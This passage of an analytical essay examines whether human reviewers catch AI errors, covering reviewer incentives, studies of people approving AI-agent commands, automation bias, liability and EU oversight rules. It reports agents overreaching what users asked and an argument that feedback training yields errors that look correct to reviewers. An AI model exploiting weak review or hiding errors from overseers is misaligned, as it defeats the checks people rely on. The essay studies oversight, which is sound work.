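The firm could get the same result without planting errors by paying the reviewer a bounty for each of the AI's own errors that she corrects. With a bounty of 0.5/*p*, she would again catch half of them, at an average cost of 0.25 per case, since the firm would pay nothing for outputs that were already right. The impossibility theorems do not rule this out, because they cover only pay that depends solely on whether the final output is correct, and a bounty also depends on what the AI first proposed. The firm would need to verify only the outputs that the reviewer changed. But at an error rate of 0.1%, she would earn a bounty of 500 once in 2,000 cases, whereas planted errors pay her 10 about once in 40. Most people would probably prefer the steadier income from planted errors,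 which would also show them sooner whether they were missing things.

Airports already plant test cases for baggage screeners. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022) describes software, required in many countries, that projects X-ray images of guns, knives or bombs onto images of real luggage. A screener who spots one learns at once that it was a test. In the United States, a screener whose monthly score falls below the standard has to take remedial training, according to *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*. Airports use the system mainly to train and monitor screeners, so the reward for staying attentive is more about keeping good standing than earning a bonus.

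Planting errors takes up 5% of reviewers' time with cases whose answer the firm already knows. The firm also has to intercept the planted errors that reviewers miss before a false payment goes out or a patient gets the wrong report. If reviewers miss half, that means intercepting about 25,000 planted errors in a million cases. At an AI error rate of 0.2%, the same cases would contain only about 1,900 real errors.

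Because planted errors far outnumber real ones, reviewers can learn what the planted ones look like. Riz à Porta and colleagues note that projected threat images sometimes look unrealistic because of visual artifacts or implausible scenarios, which could make the system less effective. A reviewer who recognises planted cases on sight can collect every bonus without examining anything else. Another problem is that a firm can plant only the errors it knows how to construct, so a good score on those doesn't show that reviewers would notice a new kind of mistake. Where the firm can't control what the AI outputs, Yin and colleagues suggest adding real cases that the AI gets wrong, though they note that this can distort the mix of cases.

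They tested their method on data from a post-election opinion survey and on protein data, estimating a quantity in each from a limited number of checked labels. Compared with the alternatives they tried, it cut the budget needed for the same precision by about 80% on the survey and 70% on the proteins. These savings came partly from a better choice of which cases to check. The reviewers were simulated and responded to bonuses exactly as in the model, so the experiments don't show that real people would. With fixed pay per case, the best plan spends as much on bonuses as on fixed pay. For fixed pay of 0.25 and 5% planted cases, this gives the bonus of 10 used above.

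Planted cases could also help a firm show that it meets the European Union AI Act's requirement for human oversight of high-risk systems. *On the Complexities of Testing for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements* (2025) compares checklists, with items such as whether the system has a stop button, with tests of whether overseers detect and override faulty outputs. A firm that already uses planted errors to set its reviewers' pay would have some evidence from such tests in its records.

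### Fines, pride and licences

Incentive collapse depends on the assumption that pay can't go below zero. Without that limit, the firm could charge reviewers for the errors they miss. At an error rate of 0.1%, it could pay a reviewer a fixed $12 per case and fine her $16,000 for each error she missed. She would choose to catch half of the errors, and the fine would cost her an average of $8 per case. Her net pay would be $4, just enough to compensate her for her effort. The firm would raise the fine as errors became rarer, but she would pay it less often, so her average net pay would stay at $4. Few people would accept this job, since a single missed error would cancel the fixed pay for more than 1,300 cases. Those who did would want extra money for the risk.

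Malpractice claims and the loss of a professional licence work like such fines, because they can cost a person far more than her pay for the case. Suppose a doctor's licence is worth $1 million to her and each missed error carries a 2% chance of losing it, for an average cost of $20,000. With the effort costs used here, she catches about 63% of errors when the AI errs once in a thousand cases, but only about 6% when it errs once in ten thousand. The threat of losing a licence therefore delays the sharp decline in checking but doesn't prevent it, unless the penalty grows as errors become rarer.

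The floor on pay can also lead a firm to give up on careful work altogether. *Toward a Bad Job Economy* (Fahn, Li and Sun, 2026) assumes that AI makes passable work much easier but careful work only a little easier. Suppose careful work always brings the firm 20, while careless work brings 20 half the time and nothing otherwise, and the firm pays only for success. Before AI, the employee needs 10 to make up for the effort of careful work and 6 for careless work. A wage of 10 gets careful work, and the firm keeps 10. AI lowers the amounts the employee needs to 9 and 2. The firm would now have to pay 14 to make careful work as attractive to the employee as careless work, which would leave it 6. If it accepts careless work instead, it pays 2 on average and keeps 8. The firm earns less than before, even though both kinds of work have become easier. It might prefer that its employees didn't use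 the AI, but Fahn and colleagues find that employees who can adopt it by themselves will do so even when both sides end up worse off. *Artificial Intelligence and the Rents of Finance Workers* (Colliard and Zhao, 2025) describes a related effect in investment firms, where better AI makes a project more likely to succeed even if the employee shirks.

These calculations leave out professional pride, whose effect depends on what people are proud of. A reviewer who takes pride in catching errors is like one paid a fixed bounty for each error, because she has less reason to look as errors get rarer. One who takes pride in examining every file properly has a reason that doesn't depend on *p*, and if her satisfaction is large enough, the firm needs no bonus. In the model of Fahn and colleagues, such motives can ensure a minimum level of effort but not the careful work above it. Wharton's summary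 of Bastani and Cachon states more bluntly that professional norms alone won't sustain attention when the AI rarely fails. That conclusion seems too strong to apply to every occupation, because the models assume, without testing it, that money motivates people at the margin. But a firm that relies on pride would still need to check whether it is working, which it can do with planted cases even if it pays no bonus.

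Reviewers' effort is also sometimes visible. Software can record whether a reviewer opened the file, which pages she read and how long she took. The average of 1.2 seconds in the Cigna documents suggests that such a record can easily expose a check that hardly took place. It is less useful for telling whether a reviewer who spent five minutes on a file was thinking or distracted. If a firm pays reviewers for time spent on the file, they will spend the time but may not read carefully.

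### Sudden switches

In the models above, effort declines gradually as the AI improves. *Delegation and Verification under AI* (Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi, 2026) finds that effort can also stop abruptly, because an employee who uses AI decides both whether to give it a task or do the task herself and, if she delegates, how thoroughly to check the result. When she finds an error, she redoes the task by hand.

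Suppose an employee gains 8 when a task turns out right and loses 6 when it turns out wrong. By hand, she gets 75% right, with effort that counts as a loss of 1, so a task is worth 0.75 × 8 − 0.25 × 6 − 1 = 3.5 to her. Using an AI that is right 65% of the time takes no effort but is worth only 3.1, so she keeps working by hand. If the AI improves to 70%, using it is worth 3.8 and she switches. If she is also a poor checker, for whom the effort of even a brief look outweighs the value of the errors she would find, she approves everything unread. Her results then drop from 75% right to 70% because the AI got better. She switches all at once, at an AI accuracy of about 68%, without first gradually working or checking less.

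A colleague who works by hand just as well but is five times as good at checking also gives the task to the same 70%-accurate AI, but she catches about 41% of its errors and gets 79% of tasks right. Under Huang and colleagues' figures, each task done by hand is worth 7.2 to the employer. Switching to the AI lowers this to 6.2 for the poor checker and raises it to about 8.3 for the good one. Before the AI arrived, the employer had no reason to care which of the two was better at checking, and probably no way of knowing.

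The jump occurs because each task has the same value in the model whether the employee gives the AI one task or a hundred, so if she gains from handing over one, she gains from handing over all. When Huang and colleagues add a cost that rises with the share of tasks handed over, she keeps some tasks and the switch becomes more gradual. When they let employees overestimate the AI's accuracy, more employees hand over work without enough checking. Rewarding visible checking has the opposite effect. In the example, the poor checker would begin to check if her employer paid slightly more than 0.43 for each unit of checking that would otherwise cost her 1.

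One clinician's results from a dataset of chest X-rays illustrate how a firm could fit the model to its own records. A case counted as right only if the answer matched an expert panel's on all 14 possible conditions. The clinician got 17 of 38 cases right without AI and 15 with it, while the AI alone got 14. With the AI, she took about a third less time per case. If the model describes her correctly, she found only 9% of the AI's errors. The scores differ by only a few cases, so they are weak evidence about clinicians in general, but her employer would have seen faster work and nearly the same results.

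## Do human reviewers catch the AI's mistakes?

Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs software, can ask its user to approve each command before running it. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports how often people stop a dangerous one. Anthropic, which makes the agent, hired 1,053 paid testers through a research firm to do coding work in a test environment. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the research firm recorded whether the tester approved it. (The dangerous command never ran.)

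Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Anthropic's AI reviewer blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. The testers stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% once they had answered 50 or more prompts, while the AI reviewer's rate stayed flat.

The AI reviewer blocked 800 commands that testers approved, and testers blocked six that it allowed. Using both would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The software developer Simon Willison points out that the AI reviewer would still have let 11% of the commands through, but the testers blocked hardly any of those.

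In the earlier example, a review cost $4, an error cost $1,000, and reviewers caught half of the errors, so review broke even when the AI erred 0.8% of the time. That break-even error rate would rise to 2.9% if reviewers caught 13.6% of errors, and to 8% if they caught 5%.

Anthropic ran the study on its own product and published it while announcing that the AI reviewer would become the default, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own code and had little to lose by approving a bad command. The study also doesn't show how often either reviewer would block a safe command, which matters because a reviewer that blocked everything would score 100%. Chance is a smaller concern, since with this many testers it would move the 13.6% by only about two points either way. Even if people caught three times as many dangerous commands when working on their own code,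 they would catch less than half as many as the AI reviewer did.

### Seeing what is wrong

Other experiments have found much higher catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people without a software background to supervise an AI assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who approved actions one at a time stopped about 60% of those seven, and automatic review by a model stopped about 54%. With so few participants, that difference is too small to mean much.

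A third group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. This group stopped only about 40% of the overreaching actions. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, then usually approved the action when the assistant asked. A person had approved 133 of the 148 overreaching actions that went ahead.

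Reviewers catch more mistakes when the approval prompt makes the problem visible. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) had 80 volunteers each judge 12 requests from an AI agent, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, a user tells the agent to send an auditor summary totals only, but the agent copies raw invoice rows into a report and asks to send it. The recipient is correct and the file name looks ordinary, so reviewers can't see the problem from the request alone. Volunteers approved 55% of the unsafe requests when the prompt gave a short description of the action, 43% when it gave the exact details, 33% when it added the user's original instructions and a log of earlier steps, and 24% when it also stated the consequence in plain words. The last drop amounts to ten requests out of 120, so it may be due to chance.

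The fullest prompt doubled the typical time per decision, from 16 to 33 seconds. People who saw it also refused 14% of the safe requests, compared with 8% for the short description. If that difference is real, then in a workplace where one request in 1,000 is unsafe, reviewers using the fullest prompt would refuse about 190 more safe requests for every extra unsafe one they stopped.

In both experiments, reviewing was the participants' only task. Half of the requests were unsafe in one experiment, and seven of 18 actions overreached in the other. Anthropic's testers, by contrast, were trying to get coding work done and saw only one dangerous command. The people and the requests also differed, so the studies don't show how much of the gap in catch rates comes from the rarity of dangerous commands alone. But the decline within Anthropic's sessions suggests that a long run of harmless prompts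 wears people down.

Paying attention doesn't help reviewers if the approval prompt doesn't show what a command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports of problems with AI agents and users' files, and finds that in 31 of them the prompt showed a command without its effects. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it allows whatever code the script contains.

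### Automation bias and the recruiters

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. A person may overlook a problem because the system didn't flag it, or follow wrong advice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence of this bias in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that the size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and whether people are accountable for the result.

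A low catch rate doesn't prove automation bias. The reviewer may have had no way of recognising the error, or may have decided that checking wasn't worth the effort, as the models of falling effort predict. An experimenter has to vary how good the AI is to find out whether a better AI makes people less careful.

Dell'Acqua ran an experiment with 181 professional recruiters. Each reviewed 44 job applications and decided whom to interview for a post that required mathematical ability. The applications came from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he could mark every decision right or wrong. He paid the recruiters their usual hourly rate, about $40 on average, plus up to $20 for accuracy. He randomly assigned them to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75% of the time, about 85% of the time or virtually always, and told those with an AI how accurate it was.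 The table leaves out the first 12 applications, which were for practice, and 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

| | No AI | 75% accurate | 85% accurate | Perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recruiters' correct decisions | 72% | 75% | 74% | 85% |
| Time per application | 20 seconds | 30 seconds | 19 seconds | 19 seconds |
| Followed the AI's advice | n/a | 53% | 74% | 85% |

Recruiters with the 85% AI took less care than those with the 75% AI, spending about 11 seconds less on each application and following the advice more often. But they took about as long as recruiters who had no AI, so the weaker AI may have made people slow down.

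The effect on accuracy is much less certain. The one-point difference between the two groups could easily be chance (p = 0.52, meaning that a gap at least this large would appear about half the time if the AI's quality made no difference). On a second measure, which also counted how confident recruiters were in each decision, the group with the weaker AI did better, but only at the border of statistical significance. Harvard Business School's AI institute, where Dell'Acqua has been a researcher, describes the results as "clear and striking" in *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, but that description fits the time recruiters spent, not the quality of their decisions.

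Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, draws a different lesson from the same figures. The better AI was right 85% of the time on its own, but recruiters using it were right only 74% of the time, so the employer would have done better using the AI alone. Even recruiters with the perfect AI got about 15% of decisions wrong by overruling it, which means they trusted it too little, the opposite of automation bias.

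Collins also doubts that the accuracy result would replicate, because the descriptions of the two imperfect AIs differed by only a few words and ten percentage points of accuracy. Practice wouldn't have made the difference much clearer, since the recruiters tried their AI on just eight applications, of which the better AI would get 6.8 right on average and the weaker one six.

### Pairs against the better of the two

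The recruiters' results fit a broader pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* To compare different tasks, they measured differences in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely scores vary. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

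The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI performed better alone. When people outperformed the AI, the pair beat both by 0.46. When the AI outperformed people, the pair fell 0.54 short of the AI. One set of experiments used the same design for several tasks. In sorting bird images, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the pair 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

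Those experiments mostly predate today's generative AI, but newer evidence shows much the same pattern. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which appeared in the earlier review. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 54 experiments that also tested the AI alone, people with AI fell 0.35 short of whichever did better alone, the person or the AI, or 0.20 short if eight outlying experiments are left out. The shortfall isn't clearly larger than in 2024, since the margins of error overlap. People with AI did better when each handled different parts of a task, although those experiments may also have differed in other ways. The researchers checked samples of only 30 papers at each stage, so the agents may have made unnoticed errors.

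Nearly all the systems in the 2024 review showed a person the AI's answer and then let them make the final decision, which is how firms often set up human oversight. As AI overtakes people at more tasks, more of these arrangements are likely to reduce accuracy. A firm may still want one, because accuracy doesn't reflect how much each mistake costs. A reviewer who corrects one $100,000 error but changes ten correct $100 decisions to wrong ones lowers the firm's accuracy and saves it $99,000.

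### Choosing the cases for people

If people help with some cases and hurt with others, the firm should try to send them only the cases where they help. Agarwal and colleagues developed a method for doing this and tested it on fact-checking.

The researchers' AI gives each statement a probability of being true, adjusted so that statements rated at 90% are true 90% of the time. Accepting the AI's verdict is therefore right 90% of the time for those statements, but only half the time for statements rated at 50%. The researchers then measure how often people are right when shown each rating. The firm should automate decisions at the ratings where the AI is more accurate than these people, and give the rest to people.

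The same measurements can be used to decide whether reviewers should see the AI's rating. For example, half of the cases sent to reviewers might be rated 40% and half 60%. If the firm hides the ratings and says only that the average is 50%, reviewers will be as accurate as they are at 50%. If it shows the ratings, their accuracy will be the average of their accuracy at 40% and at 60%. Showing the ratings is better if that average is higher, which is always true when the curve of accuracy against rating bends upwards like a bowl. Hiding them can be better if reviewers make so much less effort when the AI is confident that the curve bends the other way.

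The method saves firms from testing every possible arrangement, but it assumes that people's accuracy depends only on the rating they see. In fact, statements the AI was confident about were also slightly easier for people, so people working without the ratings did about two points better than predicted. The other predictions were more accurate.

In July 2024, 1,501 people each judged 30 statements based on Wikipedia, with ratings from OpenAI's GPT-4o to help them. They were paid for correct answers. When the AI rated a statement at 50%, people were right 62% of the time, so their judgment added accuracy. When its rating was below 33% or above 69%, the AI was more accurate on its own. That September, the researchers tested policies based on these results with new participants.

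| Who decides | Correct decisions |
|---|---|
| People, without the AI's rating | 68.9% |
| People, with the AI's rating | 72.3% |
| AI | 73.3% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people without its rating | 74.7% |
| AI if confident, otherwise people with its rating | 74.9% |

The best policy beat full automation by 1.6 points. Almost all of that gain came from choosing the right cases to send to people, since also showing them the ratings made no measurable difference.

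People spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain than when it was most unsure, yet they still gave its rating too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in what they had found themselves. Of the statements they called definitely false, 29% were true. In an earlier experiment with radiologists, the underweighting was attributed to distrust of the AI instead. A reviewer can therefore check less carefully because the AI seems reliable and still overrule it too often.

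Agarwal and colleagues also estimated the effect of using GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading model in mid-2026, if people responded to its ratings as they did to AI ratings in 2024. With web access, Sol alone was right 86.4% of the time. The best policy would give people 13.9% of statements, down from 45.5% with GPT-4o, and its estimated gain over full automation would be 0.4 points, down from 2.3. If people decided every case after seeing Sol's rating, accuracy would fall to 83.0%. Sol is probably more accurate than these figures suggest, because 12 of the 20 apparent errors the researchers checked involved a wrong or ambiguous answer key.

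The researchers call the remaining gain negligible, but a firm that reviews only the selected cases might disagree. The gain of 0.4 points comes from reviewing 13.9% of statements, so people prevent about three errors per 100 statements they review, compared with about five for GPT-4o. Each review would be worth about $29 if an error cost $1,000, and about three cents if an error cost $1.

### When people add value

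Some of people's advantage in the fact-checking experiment came from information the AI didn't have. GPT-4o couldn't search the web, while participants reported using outside sources for 64% of statements. For Sol, web access cut the estimated gain from involving people from 0.7 points to 0.4. An accounts clerk who can phone a supplier has the same kind of advantage, but she may lose it once the firm connects its AI to the supplier's records. According to Wharton, Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggests that a slightly weaker AI trained on information the reviewer doesn't have may be a better partner than a stronger one with the same information as the reviewer, because people tend to count shared evidence twice.

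Reviewers also need to recognise the error. Clearer prompts help, but the errors may become harder to spot. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that training an AI on human feedback rewards work that looks correct to people, so the errors that remain are likely to be those that reviewers miss. The argument concerns AI-generated research, where checking a result can be nearly as hard as producing it. The problem is less worrying for an invoice that a clerk can compare with a delivery note.

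People also seem to review more carefully when they have less to review. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, but only 3% of requests to run a single command. These figures don't measure how often users catch mistakes, since most commands are probably safe and users may reject a plan just because they prefer another. But plans come up less often and describe what the agent is about to do, so they give users more reason to stop and think. This is another argument for sending reviewers only the doubtful cases.

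### From the laboratory to the workplace

Experiments are good for comparing ways of setting up human review. Hossain and colleagues assigned people to different prompts, so they could test whether the prompt made a difference, and Dell'Acqua did the same with different AIs. The share of mistakes people caught in these experiments is much less likely to carry over to a workplace.

Real reviewers have some advantages over those in experiments. They know their own systems, and they could lose their jobs over a serious mistake. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) finds that software practitioners adjust their oversight to the risk, the importance of the task, their trust in the tool and the time they have. The same engineer might carefully check a command that changes a customer database but quickly approve one that renames a test file. A single average catch rate would hide this variation.

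Other differences from the experiments would make reviewers at firms worse at catching mistakes. Participants in experiments know that someone is watching them, and Hossain's sessions lasted only about 20 minutes. A claims reviewer may spend years approving decisions that are nearly always right, with more always waiting in the queue.

A firm can measure its reviewers' catch rate by planting test cases. If they find 50 of 100 planted errors, the true rate for errors of that kind is probably between 40% and 60%. Collecting 100 natural errors at an error rate of 0.1% would take about 100,000 cases, and someone would have to find the errors that the reviewers missed. Planted errors cover only the kinds of error that somebody thought to include, as *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation* (2026) notes. Anthropic's experiment has the same limit. Its commands were clearly dangerous,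 and people would probably catch even fewer dangerous commands that looked safe.

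## Do liability, insurance and legal duties keep a person in the decision?

A reviewer who catches few errors may still be worth paying for if having her reduces what the firm owes when an error gets through. In the calculations so far, the firm loses the same amount, *L*, whether or not a person approved the decision. Courts and insurers can make the loss depend on whether a person approved it, and regulators can require a person in the decision regardless of the loss.

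### What a signature is worth

Suppose the AI errs in 2% of cases and each error costs the firm $1,000 in damages. As before, a $4 review that catches half of the errors saves $10 per case, so the firm pays for it. Now suppose the firm's bill falls to $300 if somebody signed off on the decision, because the injured customer pursues the signer for the rest or settles for less. A signer who reads nothing catches no errors, but her signature takes a second or two, costs about three cents, and saves the firm 0.02 × $700 = $14 per case. In general, if the AI errs with probability *p* and each error costs the firm *D* without a signature and *S* with one, a signature that catches nothing saves *p* × (*D* − *S*) per case.

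The signature also makes careful review less attractive. With a signature, each error costs the firm only $300, so a review that catches half the errors saves $3 per case but costs $4. The firm pays $20 per case with no person, $7 with a careful reviewer and $6.03 with a signature alone. A firm that would otherwise have paid for oversight therefore buys the signature instead, and its customers suffer twice as many errors as they would with careful review.

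The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses to protect the passengers. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* gives the example of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018 after its software failed to classify her correctly. Prosecutors charged the safety driver, who had been streaming a television show, with negligent homicide, while Uber reached a civil settlement with the victim's family.

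Employers are generally liable for their employees' negligence at work, so a firm can't easily pass the damages on to its own clerk. Shifting them is more plausible if the person who signs off on the AI's decision is an independent professional with her own insurance, or works for the company that bought the AI rather than the one that made it. American radiology is an example. According to AJMC's *FAQs About AI in Radiology* (2026), malpractice law holds physicians responsible whether or not they used AI, hospitals may share the liability, and software companies have little exposure. An AI vendor therefore has reason to want a doctor's name on every report, even if the doctor adds nothing.

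Negligence law can also push firms to have people actually check decisions. American courts often use the Learned Hand formula, under which a party is negligent if it skips a precaution that costs less than the probability of harm times the size of the loss. Applied to a reviewer who catches only some errors, this is close to the break-even rule, except that the loss includes harm to other people. An insurer would have to count the full $350 for a wrongly refused test, rather than just the $17.50 it expects to repay on appeal.

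But the duty weakens as AI improves. In the $4 review example, dropping the reviewers stops being negligent once the AI errs in fewer than one case in 125. Htin adds that if a hospital buys an AI because it detects patterns doctors can't see, doctors may be unable to check its output, which would make the cost of human review effectively infinite.

### How mock juries judge a doctor who overrules AI

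Michael Bernstein of Brown University and colleagues have tested how AI changes the blame people assign to a radiologist. Their first experiment appeared in *NEJM AI* in 2025. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), more than 1,300 members of the public read about two lawsuits, one over a missed brain bleed and the other over a missed abnormality in the chest. The researchers randomly assigned participants to a version without AI or to one of four versions that gave different information about the AI.

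Participants were more likely to hold the radiologist liable for missing the problem if the AI had spotted it than if the AI had missed it too. They were more lenient when they learned how often the AI was wrong, either when it flagged a problem or when it found none. A hospital that records its AI's errors may therefore be able to defend a doctor who overruled it.

The second experiment, published in *Nature Health* in March 2026, tested whether the doctor's procedure mattered. All 282 participants read about a patient with a suspected stroke. The AI correctly flagged the brain scan as abnormal, but the radiologist found no bleeding. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug and suffered irreversible brain damage. In one version, the radiologist read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result. In the other, he read it both before and after seeing the result, and reached the same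 wrong conclusion each time.

| | Single reading, after the AI | Readings before and after the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 142 | 140 |
| Found that the radiologist failed in his duty | 106 (74.7%) | 74 (52.9%) |

The additional reading cut the share of participants who blamed the doctor by 22 percentage points, a gap that would be very unlikely if the procedure made no difference (p = 0.0002). It did not help the patient in the story, so the experiment comes close to testing the value of human effort that catches no errors. AJMC's *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability* (2026) reports that the share in the double-reading group was nearly the same as in scenarios without any AI. Reading the scan first therefore seems to have removed the penalty for contradicting a correct AI without giving the doctor further protection.

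The design can't show whether the number of readings or their order made the difference. The preprint *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* says that giving an opinion before seeing the AI's may be enough. The experiment also covered only a case where the AI was right, and participants gave individual opinions instead of deliberating as a jury.

AuntMinnie's *Malpractice suits tied to diagnostic errors, rising costs* reports an average payment of $344,197 in American radiology cases from 2010 to 2025. By a rough calculation, the additional reading would save about $75,000 per trial if the 22 points carried over directly to verdicts. At an assumed $20 per reading, it would pay for itself through lower damages only if more than one scan in 3,750 ended in such a trial. That seems unlikely, since the doctor would have to overrule a correct AI, the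 patient would have to suffer serious harm as a result, and the case would have to reach a jury. A hospital that already pays for both readings has more reason to act on the result, because it can put the unaided reading first.

Doctors can also protect themselves by agreeing with the AI. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, says in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* that the consequences of wrongly disagreeing with the AI discourage radiologists from disagreeing at all. Patients then pay for follow-up tests and treatment they may not need. If a doctor always defers to the AI, the hospital still has someone who signs off on the decision and is responsible for it, but no one independently checks it.

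The same pressure appears outside radiology. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) analysed responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. The physicians' views mattered because German courts rely heavily on medical experts they appoint. Each participant read about a cancer patient who suffered harm after chemotherapy. An AI had recommended either a standard or a nonstandard dose, and the doctor had accepted or rejected its advice. Participants then rated the doctor's decision from 1 (very unreasonable) to 7 (very reasonable).

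| Average rating | American adults | German physicians |
|---|---|---|
| Standard dose, AI agreed | 5.45 | 6.03 |
| Standard dose, AI disagreed | 5.03 | 5.79 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI agreed | 5.16 | 6.07 |
| Nonstandard dose, AI disagreed | 4.74 | 5.31 |

Americans rated a dose 0.42 points higher when the AI had recommended it, whether the dose was standard or nonstandard. Among German physicians, the difference was statistically significant only for the nonstandard dose. German adults rated the standard dose higher when the AI had recommended it, but its recommendation made no clear difference for the nonstandard dose. A doctor might therefore feel safer following the AI even where her own judgment is better. She would then catch fewer of the AI's mistakes, even though her hospital is paying her to catch them.

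### When a human reviewer makes things worse

Zanardelli (2025), in *Navigating the safe harbor paradox in human-machine systems*, gives economic rather than legal reasons to doubt many firms' assumption that a human reviewer is a "safe harbour" from the risks of full automation. His simulations compare a firm that uses only people, only a machine, or both, on tasks of varying difficulty. In these simulations, people cost more than the machine, a team costs as much as both combined, and poor performance adds a further cost.

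The following example leaves out one step of his model and uses invented numbers within his ranges. A perfectly done task is worth $100. After paying for the work, the firm keeps 50% of the output's value if a person does the task, 80% if the machine does it and 30% if both do. Errors cost $80 times the shortfall from perfect performance.

| Who does the task | Performance | Earnings before errors | Cost of errors | Profit |
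|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 50% | $25.00 | $40.00 | −$15.00 |
| Machine | 60% | $48.00 | $32.00 | $16.00 |
| Both, performing at their average | 55% | $16.50 | $36.00 | −$19.50 |
| Both, performing 1.5 times as well as the machine | 90% | $27.00 | $8.00 | $19.00 |

Zanardelli's simulations show the same pattern on hard tasks. A team of a person and a machine tends to earn the least if it only averages their abilities, but it earns the most if they make each other much better. When errors are expensive, such a team earns the most even if the machine outperforms the person. On easy and moderately difficult tasks, the machine alone usually does best.

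The poor result for averaging follows largely from the assumptions. A reviewer who corrects some of the machine's mistakes and leaves its correct answers alone would improve its performance instead of pulling it towards her own level. But in the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed, human–AI teams did worse on average than the better of the human or the AI alone, so Zanardelli's pessimistic case is plausible.

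His model doesn't include a discount on damages when a person takes part. If a person's participation cut the cost of errors by 70%, as in the signature example, the averaging team would make $5.70. The firm would make $38.40, minus a few cents for the signature, if it let the machine decide and paid someone to sign. The legal benefit of having a person present may therefore give firms a reason to keep her but not to involve her in the work.

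### European duties to involve a person

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, such as the refusal of a loan. A firm may still automate such a decision if it is necessary for a contract, if a law allows it or if the person explicitly consents. If the firm relies on a contract or consent, it must let the person ask for human intervention and contest the result. Reviewing cases only on request can be much cheaper than reviewing every case. If one customer in 50 asks for a review that costs $4, this adds an average of eight cents per decision.

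Having a nominal human reviewer may not exempt a firm from Article 22 of the GDPR. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2023 that an automated credit score can itself count as the decision if a lender draws heavily on it. The European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in November 2025, but they were still under negotiation in mid-2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*.

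Article 14 of the EU AI Act applies to systems that the law classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, education and credit assessment. Makers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, override the output and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to competent, trained staff with enough authority.

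Bauer (2026), in *Doctrine as a Fixed Point*, stresses that Article 14 calls for a human who is able to override a decision, not merely one who is present. A regulator can check whether a firm appointed and trained someone, but can't easily tell whether that person would notice an error. Bauer cites a study in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5% of the errors they made with AI. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) similarly argues that regulation can guarantee a chance to intervene, but not the skill to recognise when to use it.

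No firm has to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review reports that an amendment that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2026 to December 2, 2027. According to Bauer, the rules for AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, will now apply from August 2, 2028.

Changes to European liability law affect AI makers more directly. The revised Product Liability Directive, which covers products marketed from December 9, 2026, counts software as a product. An injured person has to prove that a defective product caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence. In some circumstances, such as when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, they can also presume the defect or the causal link, though the maker can try to rebut the presumption.

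Under the directive, a maker can't reduce its liability to the victim by showing that somebody else's carelessness also contributed to the harm. This weakens the maker's motive for putting a doctor between its AI and the patient. The directive covers injury, property damage and loss of data, but not purely financial losses such as those from a refused loan. An AI Liability Directive would have made fault easier to prove in other AI claims, but the Commission dropped it from its work programme in February 2025, and Bauer notes that it has no successor. Outside product liability, someone harmed by an AI decision must still rely mostly on national law and may struggle to show who was at fault.

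The EU's data-protection supervisor, the EDPS (2025), warns against using a human to deflect accountability for an automated system. The signature example shows why this warning is needed. If a person's presence reduces damages whether or not she catches errors, the law gives firms a reason to spend as little as possible on getting her approval.

### The doctors who signed in a second

Some US states require an insurer's doctor to review medical denials. In 2025, California added a rule that a licensed physician or other qualified health professional, not an AI tool, must decide whether care is medically necessary.

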